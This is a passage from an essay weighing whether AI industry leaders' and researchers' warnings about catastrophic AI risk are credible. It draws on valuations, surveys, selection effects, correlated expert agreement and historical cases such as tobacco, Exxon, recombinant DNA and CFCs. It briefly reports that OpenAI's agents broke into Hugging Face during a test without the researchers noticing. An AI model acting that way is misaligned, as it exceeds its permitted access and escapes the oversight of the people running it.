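Other people bore these losses, so they don't show what the warning cost Amodei. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares that could fall. Of Amodei, Altman and Musk, only Musk ran a listed company with a large AI business, SpaceX. The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* reports that SpaceX was down 1.6% when the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was down 1.2%. SpaceX also launches rockets, so its fall is weak evidence of how investors valued its AI.

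SoftBank's shares are the closest thing to a public price for OpenAI, but SoftBank's investors had received other bad news that weekend. Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 in an interview with Fortune, saying that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). In the same interview, he called it "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade (Mint, *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*, 2026).

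Delaying a trillion-dollar share sale leaves a company without the cash and makes its employees and investors wait for theirs, but it is less of a sacrifice if the company was already likely to wait. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026) cites a June report that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. However, Chen's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026) cites an earlier report that it might file as soon as September, so the decision may still have been open.

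OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. Interfax-Ukraine reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the company's revenue. Postponing a sale for safety makes a company look better than postponing it because of losses that large. Michael Burry went further and called the warnings "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth", but OpenAI's revenue grew by half in three months, which doesn't obviously fit his claim.

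Anthropic had the same fears as OpenAI but went ahead with its own listing, a contrast the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) points out. If a company worried about safety might either list or wait, neither decision is much evidence of how worried it is.

Later funding and listing news gives some idea of whether the two companies themselves lost value.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
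|---|---|---|
| March | | $852 billion in a funding round |
| September | About $2 trillion, in press reports of its listing plans | $1.4 trillion sought from investors |
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion, as prospective buyers saw it | |
| Late October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | |
| November, before Anthropic's listing | $1.2–1.3 trillion | $1.25 trillion in a funding round |
| 19 November | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $1.75 trillion at the close | |

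Comparisons of Anthropic's valuations are rough because news outlets count its shares differently. Some investors still valued the company at $2 trillion in early October, though their estimates should have fallen in September if Amodei's essay had frightened them away. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) links later cuts to these estimates to a company briefing on its finances and a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78.

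OpenAI ended the funding round valued about 47% higher than in March but 11% lower than it wanted, and it raised $15 billion instead of the $30 billion or more it had sought. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the shortfall to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the midterm elections. The warnings may have contributed indirectly, if they helped elect politicians who want to restrict AI, but nobody can separate that effect from the others.

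So there is no clear sign that the September warnings cost either company much, though they could still have been a gamble. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Every 1% off that price would have cost them about $1.5 billion in total. Amodei took a large risk by publishing his essay two months before the sale if he thought it might frighten buyers, but a small one if he expected them to ignore it. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so it will be easier to see what his next warning costs him.

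### "If they believed it, they would stop"

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful product. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Many people conclude from cases like this that the fear can't be real, since nobody would build a machine they seriously thought might kill their own family.

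Companies that keep building a technology they warn about usually answer that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it carries on, and at 9.9% if it alone withdraws, because its rivals would build much the same systems a little later. If every company stopped, the chance would fall to, say, 1%, a reduction ninety times as large. A company with these beliefs can keep building while sincerely begging someone to stop everybody, which is roughly how Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the same argument about countries, saying that America can't pause because China won't.

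Even if the race reply is right, adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk that all eight billion people die means eight million expected deaths. An executive who thinks only of himself might accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in return for billions of dollars. One who cares about everybody needs a better reason to stay, such as believing that his company makes the industry safer and that the danger would rise to 10.2% if it left.

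According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but don't expect anyone else to act responsibly, so they believe they have to build the technology themselves. He considers this an arrogant gamble for a private company. His resignation probably didn't slow the race at all. Mint quotes him as saying that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". That is a reason to leave even if leaving changes nothing, though someone who thinks only consequences matter could share all of Coxon's fears and still stay.

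The race reply depends on the 9.9% figure, which nobody can measure. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and if one withdrew, the others might relax enough to bring the danger down to 9% or 8%. A company that wants to carry on has a strong incentive to assume that withdrawing would make little difference. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

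Someone who decided to carry on first and looked for reasons afterwards would offer the same numbers. But well-meaning companies may really be stuck. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a situation in which they can't afford better practices unless their competitors adopt them too. Deutsche Bank, without taking a view on the companies' sincerity, told clients in September that it was hard to imagine companies stepping back voluntarily while rivals pushed ahead.

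A company's decision to keep building a technology it warns about is weak evidence of whether it believes its warnings. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company has a 90% chance of carrying on if it believes its warnings and a 99% chance if it doesn't. A listener who starts out 50% sure that the company is sincere should drop only to about 48% on seeing it carry on. If the company stopped, the listener should rise to about 91%.

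A company could give better evidence without stopping alone by signing a contract to halt when its main rivals do, with a large penalty for breaking it. A company that uses its rivals as an excuse to continue would dislike this contract more than one that believes its own warnings, because the believer wants the rivals to halt. Signing would still commit the company to little if everyone knew that the rivals would never agree, so the contract would be more convincing if the company also worked to bring them in.

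The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could use much of that computing power to run existing models for customers, so the contracts don't rule out a pause in building new ones. But they make a long pause more expensive, and Anthropic signed them while its leaders were saying the industry might need to slow down.

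## What insiders know, and how independent their warnings are

A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn the public probably believes the warning, but she may know no more about the danger than her listeners do. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, how people who can judge expertise rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

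Most of the public dispute over AI warnings is about the interests of the people giving them, but Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence, because outsiders can often check a claim they couldn't have worked out themselves. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone can look on the day. Outsiders can check a forecast that AI will do a certain job by next year in the same way, but not a forecast of human extinction.

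### What builders see first

The people who build an AI system see its test results and failures before anyone else, and their company decides how much to publish. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let four researchers from METR, the group that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, spend 11 weeks at the company. They reported on 5 November that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the data could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

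He may be right about the competitors, but the public then has to trust METR, which needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needs more and better concrete evidence.

Builders can also miss what their own systems are doing. OpenAI's researchers didn't know during the test that their agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

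A survey by Anthropic gives some idea of where insiders' views differ from other people's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same of theirs.

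The two groups were much closer on what such progress would do to society. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff seem to differ from the public mainly in how capable they expect AI to become, which is what they see most of at work, rather than in what they think would follow. Unemployment is also a much more familiar subject than extinction, and economists have studied it for a century.

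### Who joins and who leaves

Anthropic's staff may expect more from AI because of what they have seen there, or they may have joined because they already expected a lot. People who think AI will never amount to much rarely apply to AI companies or start them. Those who think it will be disastrous may also stay away, or leave.

Suppose that 1,000 equally able researchers include 400 doubters who think AI will stay weak, 400 optimists who think it will be powerful but manageable, and 200 pessimists who think it will be powerful and probably disastrous. A company hires 1% of the doubters, 10% of the optimists and 5% of the pessimists. Of its 54 employees, 93% expect AI to be powerful, compared with 60% of all the researchers. But only 19% are pessimists, slightly less than the 20% in the original group.

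If the company has a reputation for caution and attracts 20% of the pessimists instead of 5%, it will have 84 employees, almost half of them pessimists. An outsider who knew only the share of worried employees could mistake it for evidence from inside the laboratory, even though no employee had learned anything since joining.

Samuel Marks has remarked that Anthropic's more senior employees are more worried, and selection could explain this too. They may have seen more, but many of them probably also joined early, when the company had little to offer except its mission. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by asking employees to estimate the risk on their first day and again every year. If employees are already more worried than the public on their first day, that gap comes from selection. If the gap grows as they see unreleased models, inside knowledge or the influence of worried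 colleagues is a better explanation.

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published twelve interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They show that concern about AI can lead insiders either to stay at a lab or to leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more but said he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers they should be suspicious of her because the company pays her. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented.

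The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk shows even stronger selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that before anyone spoke, the median listener put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at about 50%. The median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and date may explain some of the gap, but people who spend an evening on this subject tend to be worried already.

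### How much 350 signatures are worth

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If they would agree with him whether or not he was right, their agreement adds no evidence to his word, however many of them there are. AI researchers are more independent than that, but they read the same papers and often know one another. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit and, as Axios reports, joined its board in September 2026. So even an outside evaluator at one organisation and a board member at another may have formed their views together.

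Statisticians have a formula for how much such connections matter. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one person's error is no guide to another's. If *r* is 1, everybody makes the same error. Call the variance of a single estimate (its average squared error, if it is right on average) *s*². The average of all *n* estimates then has a variance of

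*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Roose counted more than 350 signatories to the 2023 statement. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 350 / (1 + 349 × 0.2), or about 4.9 independent people.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 350 people count as | 1,580 people count as |
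|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 350 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between signers' errors is *r*, the effective number of independent signers cannexceed 1/*r*, however many people sign. When the correlation is 0.2, that limit is 5, and another ten thousand signatures from the same circle would add almost nothing. Ten people with little in common, whose errors have a correlation of 0.05, provide more evidence than 350 colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

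Treating correlated signatures as independent can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose each signature is only 1.1 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the signatures were independent, 350 of them would multiply the odds of danger by about 300 trillion, leaving no reasonable doubt. Five would multiply the odds by 1.6, raising a 10% probability to about 15%.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the errors in forecasts of extinction before the outcome is known. The formula also assumes that everyone is estimating the same thing, but people often sign a letter for other reasons. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard from 37 early signatories of the letter that asked for a six-month pause. Most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter.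 The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The 2023 statement is much shorter, so its signatories had less to disagree with, but they still didn't provide an estimate by signing it.

Agreement can be a sign of copying. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a standard survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. According to the paper, these are not independent judgments, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, including earlier polls of experts.

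Researchers gave answers from 0% to 100% to the same question, so they are not all repeating one figure. But a wide spread shows only the errors that people don't share. If they had all read the same mistaken book, some would still say 2% and others 40%, and every answer might be too high.

### Whether the worry or the company came first

Amodei, Musk and Altman were all voicing fears about AI by early 2015, before they ran AI companies. If AI executives worried only because it was profitable, their fears should have begun after they had something to sell. Astral Codex Ten adds that Musk promised $10 million to AI safety research after attending an early conference on it in Puerto Rico, which would be odd if he were only pretending to be afraid.

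The post overstates a little when it says Musk had no business ventures in AI in 2014. He had already invested in DeepMind, which Google bought that January. But neither he nor the other two had an AI product of their own to advertise. Since then, their stakes in AI may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

The early dates are less helpful in showing that the warnings were independent. In 2013 Amodei had a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for years, and others interested in AI safety. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in his 2015 post about the danger Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI with several others, and Amodei joined them in 2016. Because the three men drew on the same few writers and then worked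 at the same company, their warnings count as weaker evidence than warnings from three independent witnesses, even though none of them was motivated by money.

### Researchers outside the companies

If commercial interest explained the fear, researchers who don't work for AI companies should be much calmer. The largest body of evidence on this comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

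Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, and the mean was 18%. Just over half put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

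These are high numbers for people who, according to Astral Codex Ten, are mostly academics with no company affiliation. The post concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders. The survey can't quite establish that, because the leading companies now publish less at the six venues and their researchers are probably under-represented. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared industry with academia and found a median of at least 5% in both. Academics were therefore worried too, but we can't tell whether researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic were more worried, because "industry" included many firms with no stake in warnings about superintelligence.

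Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer the 2023 survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the charge that its results were biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. It also reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else's.

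That answers the charge of bias well, but it raises a problem about expertise. Some of those respondents could hardly remember considering the question, and an expert on computer vision who has never thought about superintelligence may know no more about it than a layperson. People who aren't used to probabilities may also write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". So the respondents who are closest to independent of the AI safety movement also have the least basis for their estimates.

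A survey that asked a different question gave a much calmer picture. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers at University College London describe asking more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts objects that 4% of the people invited to that survey took part, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. The results are compatible in any case, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83% said that AI spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

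Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are a useful comparison because they shared the Turing Award for the same line of research. Bengio stayed a professor in Montreal while others went to large technology companies, and he began warning publicly in 2023. LeCun isn't worried. He once worked in Hinton's laboratory, and Bengio later worked with him at Bell Labs, so the three had plenty of chances to absorb one another's errors. All three understand how neural networks work, and the fact that they still disagree suggests they disagree about something else.

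Academics have interests too. Professors get more attention if their field might end the world, and some donors pay for research on AI safety. Other academics hope to consult for AI companies or place students there, which gives them a reason not to offend those companies. AI Impacts depends on grants. Katja Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. But easy funding for studying a danger also gives researchers an interest in that danger being taken seriously. These incentives are all much weaker than a founder's shares in Anthropic. The survey's respondents also don't seem to be campaigning together, since 34% would have preferred faster AI progress over the following five years and 34% would have preferred slower progress.

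Other panels are harder to use because their members influence one another by design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They rated the risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. This can correct mistakes, but makes the final ratings less independent than the first. The study's definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, so the figures are weak evidence about extinction.

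### Forecasters without a stake

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, who have excellent records at predicting world events. Superforecasters earn nothing from AI and mostly don't belong to the field. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, and the institute offered prizes for persuasive ones. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. IDM quotes only the median AI expert's estimate of 3%, about eight times as high.

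| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% (median) |
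| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Death of all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

The outcomes and dates differ too much for exact comparison, but people closer to the technology tend to give higher figures. A commercial motive can explain very little of this, since the experts and researchers were mostly not executives with shares to sell. Either people learn something about the danger by being close to AI, or people who already take AI seriously are more likely to get close to it.

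Experts have a better track record than superforecasters on one question, the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the next 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and company leaders a little faster. What the leaders had promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, so he had some reason to like this result, but he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow.

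Superforecasters used to expect human-level AI later than experts did, but by the spring of 2026 they expected it sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the superforecasters' median date as 2047, three years before the experts'. Both dates assume that human-level AI arrives this century, and both use a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These forecasts are a reason to take company leaders fairly seriously when they say what their systems will soon be able to do, while expecting it to happen somewhat later than they say.

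When the institute checked the 2022 forecasts against events, it found no clear link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how much existential risk they expected. Their accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the 3% estimate of extinction risk to the 0.38% one.

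## Earlier technologies whose makers warned or denied

We can't yet check a forecast of human extinction against events, but enough time has passed to check what the makers of several older technologies said about the dangers. Companies usually denied the dangers. The people who warned about their own work were mostly scientists, and only some of them had money at stake.

### Tobacco and oil

According to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, researchers had been publishing solid evidence against smoking for three years when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The executives turned to John W. Hill, the head of a large public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced them it was better to fund science than to shun it, because they could then amplify the sceptics. In January 1954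 the companies placed advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, announcing a joint research committee and telling readers they did not believe their products were harmful.

Before tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer, some of their own staff already thought the evidence supported it. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

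Tobacco companies also found ways to look responsible while giving up little. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company. The document shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. The industry promoted them anyway, partly to keep governments from passing binding rules.

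Exxon's scientists forecast the danger of their company's product with some precision. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared every known projection of global warming that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if it matched the observed warming within statistical uncertainty, and 10 of the 16 projections (63%) did. Some of the 16 were high and low scenarios from a single graph. When they counted each graph or table as one projection, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate.

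On average, the company's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matches what academic and government scientists were predicting. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than predicting no warming. The company's projections averaged 67% to 75%, depending on the method and the projections included. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the simpler of the two methods.

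The company's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. But in 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

Two of the paper's three authors have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, so they have a stake in the result. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. But anyone can compare the written forecasts with the temperature record. Five of the 12 documents with projections were papers in scientific journals, so the company didn't keep all its forecasts secret. Its scientists knew about as much as outside scientists did, and a citizen in 1985 could have learned the same things from a university.

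A manufacturer's warning about its own product sounds surprising because tobacco and oil companies denied the dangers of theirs. These cases may make such warnings seem a little more surprising than they should, because historians study corporate denials that turned out to be false, and hardly anyone writes books about a company that denied a danger and was right. Mobile phone makers, for example, have denied for decades that their handsets cause brain cancer, and most large studies support them.

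### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and gave people cancer. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about eighty others argued about the hazards until midnight. Berg put off the experiment.

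In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who invented the basic technique for cloning genes, chose to sign the letter.

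Boyer and Cohen stood to gain a great deal from the technology. That November Stanford applied for a patent on their method, which eventually brought in about $250 million, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. By signing, they risked delay and public hostility to their field. But they asked everyone to pause, so they did not fall behind competitors, and the pause covered only part of the work.

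The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the research resume, with precautions that matched the risk. For the more worrying experiments, scientists would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, made these precautions formal rules in June 1976. It began relaxing them within three years, and by the early 1980s they no longer restricted most experiments. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the half-century since.

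Critics thought the scientists were keeping other people out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, and the historian Susan Wright later argued that they had reduced a political question to a technical one about laboratory safety. Luis Campos, another historian, says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human", and that the participants did not start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. When members of Congress proposed laws in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed.

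This is good evidence that the scientists wanted to stay in charge once the public was alarmed. That motive explains the 1974 letter much less well. Hardly any politicians were trying to regulate gene splicing before then, and signers who wanted to avoid outside control could have kept quiet. Berg later said that the scientists had won the public's trust because the people raising the alarm had every incentive to carry on their work undisturbed.

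They were probably sincere, then, but the danger seems to have been much smaller than they feared. In 1979 scientists at the National Institutes of Health reported a direct test of Berg's original worry. They had fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. James Watson decided he had been wrong to sign the letter, and he campaigned against the rules.

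### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard warned about nuclear weapons twice. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. That fear helped bring about the American bomb, but in November 1944 American investigators in Europe concluded from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near making one.

By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and some of the scientists at the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked were worried about how their own side would use the bomb. A committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, sent a report to Washington on 11 June. It advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. The committee predicted that an attack without warning would start an arms race at once,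 and that Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years.

On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

None of these people stood to make money from the bomb, but they did stand to gain status, since its success would make physicists the most admired scientists in the country. They risked their standing with the army, which classified both documents. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, already distrusted Szilard and had agents follow him. The warnings were secret, so the signers couldn't have been seeking publicity.

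The Franck committee correctly forecast an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee's advice to demonstrate the bomb on an island was never tried, and nobody can say whether it would have prevented the race, because Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb and Soviet spies had told Stalin about the American one.

Scientists with the same knowledge also disagreed. Four physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported in June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The petition alone would have made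 the laboratory seem more united than it was.

### CFCs

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, attacked the theory as speculation, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases were harming people's health by damaging the ozone layer. It later led an industry alliance against further rules.

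British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont supported international limits on the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) it made, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production altogether. On 15 March a NASA-organised scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

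James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont came to support restrictions on CFCs because it expected to profit from them. Its substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted the old product. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and with its large research budget the company could expect to do well in the new market. European producers suspected at the time that the Americans had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty that would help sell them.

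Other historians give more credit to the science. The timing supports them, since the evidence changed during those twenty days in March 1988 while DuPont's prospects for selling substitutes hardly did. Defenders of the commercial explanation can answer that the panel's report also made lawsuits and a total ban more likely, so it could have changed DuPont's calculations even if it changed nobody's mind about the chemistry. Both motives probably played a part. DuPont, like Philip Morris in 2009, stood to gain from rules against a real danger.

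DuPont's statements were better evidence of its interests than of the danger to the ozone layer. Anyone who waited for the company to acknowledge that danger would have waited twelve years, and by then outside scientists had measured the damage.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are the case most like the AI warnings, and that case is still unfolding. Proteins, sugars and DNA come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand. Nobody has made one, but in February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation, and they chose this as one. "Everybody thought this was cool," John Glass, who attended, told Ornes. The foundation awarded one group $3 million to design and build mirror cells, according to McCarty and Moorhouse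 in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), along with a 299-page technical report. Glass signed it, and so did Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. The signers argued that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by their shape, might fail to notice mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. If mirror bacteria escaped, they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants worldwide. The signers thought somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

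The signers who had worked on mirror cells gave up a scientific goal that some had pursued for years, but they kept their livelihoods. They recommended continuing work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. Abandoning a distant project with no sales also means giving up much less than abandoning a company's main product. In return, they received worldwide attention, and some now help run a non-profit that studies the risk. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works, states in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that neither it nor its staff received any funding for the research.

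Ornes describes how the concern spread. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation already worried about biological catastrophes, began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT. In February 2022 Esvelt explained his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the question to ecologists and immunologists, who took it to others. The 38 signatures are therefore not independent warnings. But the group included people from separate fields and asked them to find a flaw in the argument, which is a better way to catch a shared mistake than asking them to sign something. Two Purdue chemists, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, had also reached much the same conclusion in 1992, writing that escaped mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life.

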